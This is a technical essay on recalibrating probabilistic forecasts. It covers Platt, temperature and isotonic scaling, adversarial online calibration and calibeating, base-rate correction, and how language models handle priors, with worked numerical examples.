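Isotonic regression, which Zadrozny and Elkan proposed a year later, assumes that events with higher stated probabilities never happen less often. It finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the outcomes. Suppose a system has made 20 predictions at each of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and 10, 13, 11 and 16 of them came true. The frequencies are 50%, 65%, 55% and 80%, which fall between the second group and the third. Isotonic regression merges those two groups, giving 24 successes out of 40, or 60%. The frequencies are now 50%, 60%, 60% and 80%, which never fall, so the procedure stops. The method fits the positions of the steps to the data, but the steps at the ends can rest on very few cases. If the ten predictions with the highest stated probabilities all came true, the function turns every equally high probability into 100%, and a single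 failure then receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

Platt scaling fits a straight line in log-odds:

reported log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

John Platt introduced Platt scaling in 1999 for classifiers that produced scores rather than probabilities. When applied to probabilities, it uses the same line, with slope a and shift b, that helps diagnose miscalibration from a reliability diagram. The shift can correct a wrong prior, as in the sepsis model whose log-odds were all 0.81 too low, and the slope can correct overconfidence. Because Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, it needs much less data than correcting ten bins separately. It can't fully repair an error that doesn't follow a straight line, such as overconfidence at 70% and 99% combined with underconfidence at 90%. Early comparisons found that isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling when there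 was enough data.

Temperature scaling has only one number to estimate. A classifier computes a log-score gᵢ for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the scores by the same number T:

pᵢ = exp(gᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ/T)

If three answers have log-scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Dividing the log-scores by a temperature of T = 2 changes the probabilities to 51%, 31% and 19%. The order stays the same, but the probabilities are closer together. Developers usually choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on cases they kept out of training.

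With two possible outcomes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the shift. The forecaster with a hundred predictions needs a temperature of about 2.6. The method assumes that her 90% and 10% forecasts are equally overconfident, so it can use all hundred outcomes to estimate one number. This reduces the standard error at 90% from 6.5 points to 4.6. If her 90% forecasts were overconfident but her 10% forecasts were well calibrated, the method would miscalibrate the 10% forecasts.

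Temperature scaling became popular after a 2017 study by Guo and colleagues. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the method matched or outperformed histogram binning, isotonic regression and other more complex methods on a wide range of neural networks and datasets. More flexible versions have a weight for every pair of classes, which means estimating 10,100 numbers for 100 classes. These versions usually overfit unless there is a lot of data.

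All four maps use only the original probability, so they give the same correction to every forecast with the same probability. The 80% forecasts that were too low for politics and too high for sport were calibrated overall, so the maps would leave them unchanged. A separate map for each topic would fix this, but each map would have less data unless the topics shared some of it. Applying a shifted map separately to the probabilities of an event and its opposite can also stop them from adding up to 100%.

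These maps also do not correct wrong answers, because they change a model's confidence but not its predictions, as *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) notes. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) gives an example using yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Raising the temperature improved the calibration and Brier score of Gemma-31B and made less difference to Qwen2.5-72B, which was already better calibrated. But whenever a model had favored the wrong answer, it still favored it afterwards.

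### Results for language models

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted all four maps to the stated confidence of two small language models on half of the answers and tested the maps on the other half. The table gives the expected calibration error.

| Model and questions | No map | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
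| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

Platt scaling removed most of the error in all four cases, but temperature scaling did so only on MMLU, probably because it can't lower a stated confidence from above 50% to below it. The log-odds stay positive at any temperature, whereas Platt scaling can shift them below zero. If a model's stated confidence is 80% but its accuracy is 20%, temperature scaling can lower the confidence only to about 50%, which leaves an error of 0.30. A classifier choosing among 100 classes doesn't have this problem, because a high temperature can reduce its top probability to nearly 1%. This difference may be why the good results of 2017 don't carry over to stated confidence.

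Platt scaling can produce errors this close to zero even when a model's ratings contain almost no information. In that case, the best map has a slope near zero and gives every answer a confidence close to the overall accuracy, which lowers the error without making the ratings more useful. Histogram binning increased the error on MMLU, which shows that a map can increase the error on new cases even if it fits the cases used to fit it well.

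*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared the same four methods in a system that expresses confidence in words, and also found Platt scaling consistently the best. Platt scaling preserves the order of the ratings if its slope is positive. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found a positive slope in all 22 combinations of model and task it tested. A negative slope would mean that the model was right less often when it claimed more confidence, and Platt scaling would then reverse the order.

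All these results depend on new questions resembling the ones used for calibration. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) says calibrated confidence should stay reliable on new data from the same distribution. It also notes that calibration makes confidence comparable across models, so a system can judge which of two models is more likely to be right about a particular question. If the questions change, one model's calibration map may lose more accuracy than the other's, which would make the comparison misleading.

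*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that the language model Mistral-7B was overconfident at medium and high confidence on questions outside the training distribution. Temperature scaling reduced the overconfidence, but high-confidence answers were still right less often than the model's probabilities implied. A correction fitted to easier questions will usually be too small for harder ones. Refitting it to new outcomes helps only until the questions change again.

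### Calibration against any sequence of outcomes

A system that corrects itself after every outcome doesn't have to rely on one old sample. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that calibration can be guaranteed without assuming anything about future outcomes if the forecaster chooses each forecast partly at random. The randomness is needed because an adversary who knows each forecast in advance can always make the forecaster miscalibrated. In Foster and Vohra's setting, the adversary may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but must choose each outcome before seeing the result of the random choice.

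*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) restates the theorem that there is a randomised forecasting method which, on every sequence of outcomes, is almost certain to end up with the reliability part of the Brier score below any positive tolerance. The probability here comes entirely from the forecaster's random choices, not from any assumption about the weather.

To see why this works, suppose a forecaster can use only multiples of 10%. For each one, she keeps a running surplus, which is the number of rainy days minus the sum of her forecasts, counting only the days she gave that forecast. Her 40% forecasts have been too low, with a surplus of +3, and her 50% forecasts have been too high, with a surplus of −3. She tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50%. The table shows how the surplus changes for the forecast she makes.

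| Weather | If the coin picks 40% | If the coin picks 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | +3 becomes +3.6 | −3 becomes −2.5 |
| Dry | +3 becomes +2.6 | −3 becomes −3.5 |

The adversary wants rain after a 40% forecast and a dry day after a 50% forecast, but it must choose the weather before the coin lands. Either choice is about as likely to improve the forecaster's record as to worsen it. On average, the harm slightly exceeds the improvement because the two forecasts are 10 points apart, but she can make this difference as small as she likes by using a finer scale.

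She can always find a suitable forecast or pair of forecasts. The surplus for 0% can't be negative, because the number of rainy days can't be less than zero, and the surplus for 100% can't be positive. So between them there must be either a forecast with a surplus of zero, which she can use without a coin, or a positive surplus next to a negative one. If the two surpluses differ in size, she uses a weighted coin. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) develops this technique and also shows that a weaker standard, continuous calibration, doesn't require randomness. Under that standard, as in logical induction, the test blurs the boundaries between neighboring forecasts.

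*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) proves that a forecaster can be calibrated against any adversary, but the proof doesn't construct the method. If she knew the adversary's strategy, even a random one, she could be calibrated by announcing the probability of rain under that strategy each day. If she uses a limited set of forecasts over a limited number of days, the game has finitely many strategies. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that a single random forecasting strategy does equally well against every adversary. Hart shows that N³ days are enough for a calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 0.1 and a million for 0.01.

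If a forecaster allows a fixed margin of error, the error beyond that margin can shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that this rate can't be improved in general, so halving the error beyond the margin takes about four times as many forecasts.

A forecaster can be calibrated in this way without knowing anything about the weather. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone can't distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure. Testing selected days separately doesn't fully solve this, because randomised methods can pass any countable list of such tests. Foster and Vohra also describe Alvaro Sandroni's theorem that if a test has a fixed end date and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing can pass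 it too.

### Keeping what the original forecaster knows

*Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary* (Kuleshov and Ermon, 2017) combines this guarantee with the knowledge in an existing model. The method divides the model's probabilities into ranges, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and runs a separate calibrated forecaster in each. When the model outputs 73%, the forecaster for 70–80% supplies the probability that is reported. Once the outcome is known, only that forecaster updates its record. The method is similar to histogram binning, but a randomised forecaster replaces the fixed frequency in each bin.

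For a suitable proper score and any tolerance ε above zero, Kuleshov and Ermon's method guarantees that in the long run, for any sequence of outcomes, the new forecasts have a calibration error of at most ε and an average score at most ε worse than that of the original forecasts. The limit on the loss in score holds because, under a proper score, a calibrated forecaster does at least as well in the long run as any constant forecast. Within a narrow range the original forecasts are nearly constant, so the new ones score about as well or better.

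The score has to be proper. Suppose an event happens every third time and the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. A calibrated forecaster who sees no pattern says 1/3 each time and gets an average penalty of 0.44, while one who always says 0 gets 0.33. Under such a rule, no method can guarantee both calibration and an equally good score. The same applies to maps fitted to a fixed sample.

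In one of Kuleshov and Ermon's simulations, a model said 70% before every event that happened and 30% before every event that didn't. It separated the cases perfectly, but its probabilities weren't extreme enough, so its Brier score was 0.09. A calibrated forecaster without access to the model's output converged to 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25. The method that combined the two learned to turn 70% into 100% and 30% into 0%, and was well calibrated after about 300 observations. When the model instead produced pure noise and an adversary chose the outcomes, the combined method became calibrated but not very accurate.

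They also tested the method on real data. For a model that predicted type 1 diabetes from the genes of 3,443 people, recalibration made the probabilities almost perfectly calibrated, and the average squared error came within 0.01 of the original model's. This is consistent with the guarantee that recalibration will not make scores much worse, though it may not improve them.

Guarding against every possible sequence of outcomes slows learning. Each forecaster learns only from the cases in its own range, so with ten ranges that receive equal numbers of cases, the method needs about ten times as many outcomes to reach the same calibration error. For the Brier score, the theorem requires 120 ranges for a tolerance of 0.05. Ordinary histogram binning learns faster if outcomes are independent and their frequencies stay constant.

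### Calibeating

Foster and Hart (2022) show in *Calibeating* that a system can guarantee a better Brier score than the original forecasts whenever those are miscalibrated. The Brier score is the sum of a penalty for miscalibration and a refinement score, which equals uncertainty minus resolution. Calibeating means achieving a long-run Brier score no higher than the original forecaster's refinement score, so the new forecasts beat the original ones by at least the full penalty for miscalibration.

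The simplest method replaces each forecast with the past frequency of the event on the occasions when the original forecaster gave that forecast. Suppose a system says 80% every time and is right 60% of the time. Its Brier score is

0.6 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.28

The past average approaches 60%, and the Brier score of a constant 60% forecast is

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

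The gain of 0.04 is the squared calibration error, (0.8 − 0.6)². Anyone could calculate this correction once the outcomes are known. Foster and Hart prove that a system can obtain the same long-run gain without randomising while the outcomes are still arriving, even if an adversary chooses both the original forecasts and the outcomes.

Learning the correction has a cost, because the past average is unreliable at first. After a single success it is 100%, and if the next prediction fails, the penalty is the largest possible. For yes-or-no outcomes and m different original forecasts, the average extra penalty after t predictions is at most

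m × (ln t + 1) / t

In the 80% example, m is 1. After 100 predictions the bound is 0.056, which is more than the gain of 0.04. It falls below the gain only after about 150 predictions. The bound is for the worst case. If the outcomes are independent and the first prediction stays at 80%, the corrected forecasts will on average have a worse total score than the uncorrected ones for about the first 23 predictions and a better one after that.

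Foster and Hart also give a version that starts more cautiously. After r successes in n earlier cases with the same original forecast, it outputs (r + ½)/(n + 1), which is 50% at the start and 75%, not 100%, after one success. The bound is a quarter as large, so the improvement is certain after about 27 predictions. No method can guarantee that the extra penalty shrinks faster than in proportion to (log t)/t.

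The corrected forecasts need not be calibrated themselves. If the first three outcomes are a success, a failure and a success, the averages after each outcome are 100%, 50% and 67%. Because the average keeps changing, very few cases may share any one value, and the forecasts can fail a strict calibration test. Foster and Hart therefore describe a second method that both calibeats the original and is calibrated to within a chosen tolerance. It runs a randomised calibrated forecaster separately for each original forecast, much like Kuleshov and Ermon's method, but it is slower than the first method. If it reports only multiples of 10%, the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement in the 80% example until about 2,600 predictions.

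A system can calibeat several forecasters at once by taking the past average for each combination of their forecasts. If one model forecasts 80% and another 60%, the system looks up how often the event happened when they gave those two forecasts. This can reveal information that neither forecast provides alone. But two models with ten possible forecasts each produce 100 combinations, and three models produce 1,000, so most of the averages will soon be based on very few cases.

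### Other proper scores

Someone who uses a forecast to make decisions may care about a score other than the Brier score. In *Proper Calibeating* (2025, revised June 2026), Foster and Hart extend their results to all bounded proper scoring rules. These exclude the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit. Their earlier paper handles that score by adding a small constant to the counts, so that the past average never reaches 0% or 100%.

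If the penalty for miscalibration approaches zero under the Brier score, it also does so under every bounded proper score. This is useful to someone who always takes the action that would be best if the stated probability were right. If the forecasts are calibrated, then in the long run she couldn't have done noticeably better by taking some other action every time she saw a particular forecast.

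Calibeating a forecaster under one proper score does not guarantee calibeating it under another. In Foster and Hart's example, five of ten events happen. One forecaster says 20% five times and 80% five times, while another says 50% six times, 0% twice and 100% twice. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the better Brier score (0.15 against 0.16, where lower is better) but a slightly worse spherical score, which is also proper (0.1757 against 0.1754, where lower is again better). The rankings differ because the two scores give different weight to being certain about a few cases and being fairly confident about all of them.

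The past-average method calibeats under every proper score whose penalties change gradually with the forecast. It can fail under scores whose penalties jump, such as the plain error rate. Suppose an event alternates between not happening and happening, starting with a day when it doesn't happen, and the original forecaster always says 80%. Someone who bets on the event whenever the forecast is at least 50% will lose half her bets. If the past-average method starts at 50%, it forecasts 50% before every failure and less than 50% before every success, so she would lose every bet if she used its forecasts instead. Foster and Hart show that the randomised method avoids this problem and calibeats under all bounded proper scores simultaneously.

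### When frequencies change or outcomes are late

The calibeating guarantee for the past-average method holds even if frequencies change, but it only ensures a score about as good as the best single replacement for each forecast value would have earned. Suppose a system makes 1,000 forecasts of 80%. Of the first 500, 90% come true, and of the next 500, only 30%. The past average is about 90% at the halfway point and falls slowly to 60% by the end, so it stays far above the new rate throughout the second half. Its Brier score is about 0.24. This meets the guarantee, because the best single replacement for 80% over the whole period would have been 60%, which also scores 0.24. Someone who noticed the change at once and switched from 90% to 30% would have scored 0.15. Averaging only the most recent outcomes would adapt faster, but each average would be noisier.

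These methods also assume that the system learns each outcome before making the next forecast. If a system makes 1,000 forecasts about 2040, it will have no past average for them until then. In the meantime, it can only use corrections from questions that resolve sooner, and these theorems don't guarantee that those corrections will apply to the 2040 forecasts.

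## Changing the prior or adjusting the reported probability

A recalibration map changes the probability a system reports, but not its prior or how it weighs evidence. If the prior or the weighing is wrong, the system could correct that instead. The two corrections may give the same probabilities on cases already in the log, but they can give different ones when the base rate changes, when new evidence arrives, or when someone asks about several alternatives at once.

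### Reading the source from the slope and intercept

Let π be the correct prior and e the evidence, both in log-odds, so that the correct answer is π + e. Suppose a system starts from a prior π′ and multiplies the evidence by k:

reported log-odds = π′ + k × e

Solving this for e and substituting it into π + e gives

correct log-odds = (1/k) × reported log-odds + (π − π′/k)

This is the straight line one can fit to a record of resolved predictions. Its slope is 1/k, so a system that gives evidence twice its proper weight has a slope of 0.5. When k is 1, the intercept is π − π′, the error in the prior. For other values of k, the intercept also depends on k, unless the system starts at even odds (π′ = 0).

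The table shows four systems working where 10% of cases are positive, which is a correct prior of −2.20 in log-odds.

| Fault | Prior used | k | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior | 50% | 1 | 1 | −2.20 |
| Evidence counts double | 10% | 2 | 0.5 | −1.10 |
| Both | 1.2% | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sound conclusion, but the report doubles its log-odds | 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The second system has the right prior and a large intercept, while the third has a badly wrong prior and no intercept. These two systems report the same probability in every case, so we can't tell them apart by their outcomes, however many we collect.

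If all cases share one prior and the system reports what it concludes, the base rate (the share of positive cases) gives π, and the system's own prior is π′ = k × (π − intercept). If the log mixes questions with different priors, a single line can't separate the two errors. If all the reports are close together, even k can't be estimated, because many lines fit one cluster of points. The most direct check is to ask the system for a probability before it sees the evidence.

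A low slope can come from random variation in a system's answers as well as from a k that is too high. Even if the system weighs evidence correctly, its most extreme answers are then partly extreme by luck. In a simple model with normal distributions, random variation as large as the spread of the evidence among cases with the same outcome cuts the slope to 0.5. Averaging repeated answers would help in this case, but giving evidence less weight would be the wrong correction.

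Pooling different kinds of case can also mislead. Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, warn that calibration estimates based on pooled frequencies can confound explanatory variables. For example, the forecaster with a hundred predictions may have made her fifty 90% forecasts about one kind of event and her fifty 10% forecasts about another, with no evidence about any individual case. The pooled line would still have a low slope, but the cause would be two wrong priors, one too high and one too low, rather than a mistake in weighing evidence. Budescu and Johnson recommend estimating the probabilities from a statistical model that allows for such differences.

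The form of the question also limits which errors one can diagnose. Shavit describes judges who overrate a common cue because they don't allow for how often it occurs. Asking them to rate one outcome after the cue can expose this error, but asking which of two outcomes is more likely can't, because the error changes both ratings by the same factor.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

A wrong prior is the easiest fault to repair if everything else is sound. Take a classifier trained on data in which half the cases were positive, and now used where only 10% are. The correction is

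new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The prior odds have fallen from 1 to 1/9. An output of 80% has odds of 4, and multiplying them by 1/9 gives 4/9, a probability of about 31%. The table compares this correction with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant.

| Classifier's output | Corrected for the base rate | Temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 81% |
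| 80% | 31% | 67% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 3% | 33% |

No temperature can make this repair, because temperature scaling can't take a probability across 50%. The classifier would go on giving 50% to cases of which only 10% are positive. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling alone often left systematic bias in the class probabilities, and added a shift for each class. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the formula, in which gᵢ is the classifier's log-score for class i and bᵢ is the shift:

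pᵢ = exp(gᵢ/T + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ/T + bⱼ)

With two classes, this is Platt scaling.

The base-rate correction assumes that positive and negative cases each look the same as they did before. That fails if, for example, patients without the disease at a new hospital more often have other illnesses that resemble it. The same test result is then weaker evidence, so correcting the prior is not enough. The correction also assumes that the probabilities were right in the old setting. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) describes a correction that uses only shifts, but also rescales the probabilities in its experiments on a standard set of small images, because they were miscalibrated even when the base rate had not changed.

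The new base rate can come from published statistics or a count of recent cases, neither of which requires matching predictions with outcomes. A procedure that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002 can also estimate it from cases whose outcomes are unknown. The system averages its probabilities over the new cases, treats the average as the new base rate, corrects every probability accordingly, and repeats these steps until the average stops changing.

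Suppose a classifier has only two outputs, 80% and 20%, and both were calibrated when half the cases were positive. If only 10% of new cases are positive, 26% of them will get the higher output. The procedure's estimate of the base rate starts at 50%, moves to 36%, 27%, 22% and 18%, and eventually settles at 10%. If the classifier instead doubled its log-odds, reporting 94% and 6% for the same cases, the estimate would settle at 23%, so the scale of the log-odds has to be right before the procedure can find the base rate.

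*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) adds that the old prior in the formula must be the one consistent with the system's probabilities. For a language model that classifies texts without any training on the task, that prior is implicit and may be quite different from each category's share of a training set.

### Why one map can't suit every event

Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove that if a map depends only on the stated probability and must keep coherent probabilities coherent, it has to leave every number unchanged, so it can't improve them. Dawid's objection relied on what a forecaster had already learned from her record, but this proof doesn't require a record.

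The proof starts with n events that the forecaster considers equally likely, exactly one of which will happen. Each has a probability of 1/n, and the map f turns it into f(1/n). The new probabilities must add up to 1, so

n × f(1/n) = 1, and therefore f(1/n) = 1/n

Now take the event that one of the first m of them happens. Its original probability is m/n. After the map, its probability must equal the sum of its parts:

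f(m/n) = m × f(1/n) = m/n

If n can be any whole number, this covers every fraction between 0 and 1.

An adjustment that turns 90% into 70% and 10% into 30% works for a forecast of rain, because the probabilities of rain and no rain still add up to 100%. But in a race between ten equally matched horses, it raises each horse's reported chance of winning from 10% to 30%, for a total of 300%.

One of the proof's four assumptions is that there are enough equally likely events. This is hard to reject, because Kadane and Fischhoff show that anyone who accepts a continuous distribution for some quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, has all the events the proof requires.

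A system could give up coherence, and if it only ever answers isolated yes-or-no questions, its contradictions might never show. Kadane and Fischhoff reply that the new probabilities must be coherent because they are frequencies. However, a calibration curve combines frequencies from many kinds of event, and the horses don't fit the curve. Exactly one horse wins each race, so 10% forecasts for ten equal horses come true 10% of the time however little the forecaster knows, and the curve's 30% must have come from other forecasts.

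This is a reason to let the map depend on the event as well as the number, as Kadane and Fischhoff allow. A forecaster who predicts rain too often can lower an 80% chance of rain to 70% and raise the 20% chance of no rain to 30%, provided she doesn't turn every 80% into 70%. Someone whose ranges are meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true value, but are too narrow, needs to lower the 50% for values inside the range and raise the 50% for values outside it. The base-rate correction likewise turns the classifier's 50% for "positive" into 10% and its 50% for "negative" into 90%.

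The proof's remaining assumption is that the original probabilities were coherent. Those of people and language models often aren't, so the proof doesn't rule out a map for them. Kadane and Fischhoff still doubt that one would help much, because the numbers people give depend on how someone asks for them. People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, perhaps because they expect a certain difficulty beforehand and stay close to it. If they expect to get 70% right and say so on every test, a map fitted to a test on which they got 60% right will lower 70% to 60%. On an easier test, on which they get 80% right, the map makes them 20 points underconfident instead of 10. Kadane and Fischhoff advise using a map only under the conditions in which the miscalibration was measured, and would rather improve the judgments themselves through quick feedback. If their explanation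 is right, the miscalibration comes from a wrong prior about the test's difficulty, and it is better to correct that prior than to apply a map.

### The effect of dividing the alternatives differently

The proof doesn't apply to temperature scaling when there are more than two alternatives, because each new probability depends on the whole list. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.5 for rain, 0.25 for snow and 0.25 for a dry day. At a temperature of 2, each new probability is proportional to the square root of the old one, so the new probabilities are about 0.41, 0.29 and 0.29. They still add up to 1, apart from rounding.

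But if she lists only rain and no rain, at 0.5 each, the same temperature changes nothing. Rain is 41% likely on one list and 50% likely on the other, although she believes exactly the same things about the weather. If she divides the half without rain into m equal parts, the probability of rain becomes

1 / (1 + √m)

With a hundred parts it is 9%.

This problem arises in language models whenever wrong answers can be either grouped together or listed separately. The alternatives to "Canberra" might be one option called "another city" or fifty named cities, and a temperature fitted to one list may not suit the other. A designer can avoid contradictions by choosing the most detailed list in advance, scaling its probabilities, and adding up the results, but the final probabilities still depend on the list she chose.

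The base-rate correction avoids this problem. If the odds of rain fall ninefold, rain ends up at 10% on both lists, and snow and a dry day get 45% each on the longer one. There are also methods that work on full distributions. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) proposes one with a single adjustable number and illustrates it with forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters.

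### Calibrating the prior alone

Correcting the prior does no good if the system's final answers don't change. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models, asking them how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a behavior was socially acceptable. For each question, they recorded the model's probability before and after it saw some piece of evidence, along with its estimates of how likely the evidence was if the answer was yes and if it was no. They then used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the final probability should have been, given the first probability and the two estimates. They measured inconsistency as the difference between this figure and the probability the model actually gave after the evidence.

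The models were far from consistent with direct questions, where the root mean square difference ranged from about 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Atwell and colleagues then used known answers to fit an isotonic map to the models' priors. Calibrating only the priors increased the inconsistency. When they also multiplied the odds of each final answer by the factor that calibration had applied to the odds of the prior, the inconsistency fell below its original level. Both changes are averages over the models, each of which answered every question five times.

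For example, suppose a model's prior and its estimates imply a final probability of 60%, but it reports 80%. Calibration then divides the prior odds by nine, which lowers the implied probability to 14%. If the reported probability stays at 80%, the gap grows from 20 points to 66. If its odds are also divided by nine, the reported probability falls to 31% and the gap is about 16 points.

The correction reduces the inconsistency from 20 points to 16, but it doesn't reduce the model's overreaction to the evidence. It moves the model's answer and the implied one by the same amount in log-odds, so the gap between them stays at 0.98. The gap is smaller in percentage points only because a given difference in log-odds covers fewer points in that part of the scale. Atwell and colleagues had known answers only for the priors, so their experiment doesn't show whether the adjusted final probabilities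 were better calibrated.

### Whether a language model has a prior to revise

Researchers can only measure a language model's prior by how it answers before it is given any evidence, because the model doesn't store the prior as a number they could look up and change. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona et al., 2025) did this by asking open models about a coin flip in 50 wordings, and every model favored heads.

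Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever frequency of heads the prompt gave. Instruction-trained models did slightly better. Example flips worked better than descriptions of the coin, and adding three to the prompt helped a lot, although even a hundred didn't eliminate the error. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update roughly as Bayes' theorem requires and that most of the error comes from their priors. The updating rule that best fitted the models' behavior also gave older flips gradually less weight.

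*BayesBench* (2026) suggests that the problem is instead how models weigh evidence. It showed models 100 coin flips one at a time and compared their predictions with those of an ideal reasoner that initially considers every bias equally likely. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. A strong prior could also keep predictions near 50%, but overshooting is much harder to explain that way. *Martingale Score* (2025) lists further conflicting results, including a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues that rejected the idea that models learn from examples in a Bayesian way. If that study is right, a model's "prior" is only a convenient summary of how it answers certain prompts.

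The most direct way to test whether a model can revise its prior is to tell it a new base rate and see how far its answers move. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six families of open models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. One prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as 20%, and another gave it as 80%. Going from the first to the second should raise the log-odds that any given text is AI-written by ln 16, or 2.77. Models trained only to predict text moved by 6% to 51% of that amount. Even at 51%, the probability for a text with evenly balanced evidence would rise only from 33% to 67%, when it should rise from 20% to 80%.

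After post-training, five of the six model families shifted their probabilities too far, and by different amounts for different texts. The unevenness is the more serious problem because a program could correct a model that always moved by half the right amount, but no single shift can correct uneven errors. All the models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, and most were poor at recognizing AI text, so larger models may behave differently. For models like these, it seems safer to leave the new base rate out of the prompt and adjust the model's output for it afterward.

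### The case for each repair

Correcting the prior makes sense when the base rate has changed and the rest of the system works. The correction requires one number, the new base rate, which may be available before any prediction has resolved. The corrected probabilities are coherent if the original ones were. When the base rate changes again, the system only has to replace that number, whereas an adjustment fitted to past outcomes has to be refitted to new ones unless someone knows what caused the change.

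Changing the prior to compensate for an error elsewhere can make other probabilities wrong. The doctor in the clinic where 10% of patients have the disease should say 57% after a positive test. If she gives the test double weight, she says 94%. Lowering her prior to 0.9% would bring her back to 57% after a positive test, but she would then give an untested patient a 0.9% chance of having the disease instead of 10%. She needs to correct the weight she gives the test and leave her prior at 10%.

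Few systems have a weight that anyone can adjust, but the one described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does. A language model gives each new observation two scores from 0 to 10, one for how typical it would be if the event were going to happen and one for how typical it would be if the event weren't. A program turns the two scores into a change in log-odds, which it can multiply by a factor below 1 if the changes have been too large. Asking the model directly for the change in log-odds gave inflated figures that often had the wrong sign.

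Adjusting the reported probability is the best option when nobody can see inside the system or when several errors are mixed together. Errors sometimes offset one another. BASIL also told the models that the user expected a particular outcome. This raised GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency by 0.097 where it had moved too far towards that outcome and lowered it by 0.104 where it had moved too little. Training such a model to ignore the user's opinion would remove one error and expose the other. A map fitted to outcomes corrects the remaining error, whatever its source. Adjusting the report is also the right repair when the system reaches a sound conclusion but reports it badly. However, the map needs resolved predictions, may stop working when conditions change, and can give contradictory answers about related events.

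### Counting the data twice

A developer could use both repairs by correcting the prior first and then fitting a map to any remaining error. If she instead fits the map to the classifier's original outputs and applies it after correcting the prior, she makes the same correction twice. Correcting the prior rightly lowers the classifier's 80% to 31%, but the map then lowers it further to 5%.

The same evidence can also be counted twice, once in the prior and again as separate evidence. In the doctor's example, having symptoms raises the chance of disease from 2% to 10%, which multiplies the odds by 5.4. If she starts from 10%, counts the symptoms again, and then adds the positive test, she gets 88% instead of the correct 57%. The mistake is easy to miss because each step looks reasonable on its own.

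The effect can be hard to see in the forecasts themselves. Someone who considers every bias of a coin equally likely, and then sees seven heads in ten flips, should be about 89% sure that the coin favors heads. If she uses that result as her prior and updates on the same ten flips again, she becomes 96% sure, but her probability of heads on the next flip only rises from 67% to 68%.

Choosing a prior after seeing the evidence is worse, because it allows any conclusion. After the doctor's positive test, a prior of 7.7% leads to a probability of 50%, and a prior of 43% leads to 90%. A system could work backward from a preferred answer to the prior that produces it, and the evidence would then have no effect on the answer. It is safer to fix the prior, or at least the rule for choosing it, before looking at the case.

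It is legitimate to estimate a prior from other cases, as when a hospital uses last year's patients to set the prior for a patient who arrives today. Saerens's procedure is less clearly legitimate, because it estimates the base rate from the same cases whose probabilities it corrects. This overlap is harmless in a batch of 1,000, where each case contributes only a thousandth of the estimate. But in a batch of five, each case contributes a fifth, so it would be better to estimate the base rate for each case from the other four.

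Language models that forecast in several steps are especially prone to double counting, because at each step they read the probability they wrote at the previous one. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* guards against this by removing the current probability from the summary before asking the model to score a new observation. The rest of the summary stays in the prompt so the model can judge whether the observation adds anything new.

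Revising a prior departs from Bayes' theorem if the system had been certain of the old prior, even when the revision uses data from other cases. A system can avoid this by being uncertain about its prior from the start. It would give some probability to a base rate of 10%, some to 50%, and so on, and update those probabilities once for each outcome.

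## Hierarchical Bayesian models of a system's own errors

A system can treat its own miscalibration the way it would treat an uncertain base rate. It assigns a probability to each possible degree of miscalibration and updates those probabilities as outcomes arrive. Unlike a fixed recalibration map, this approach tracks how uncertain the correction is. It also lets a system with thousands of resolved predictions about sport and only ten about medicine use its sport record to help correct its medical predictions.

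### The first number as a measurement

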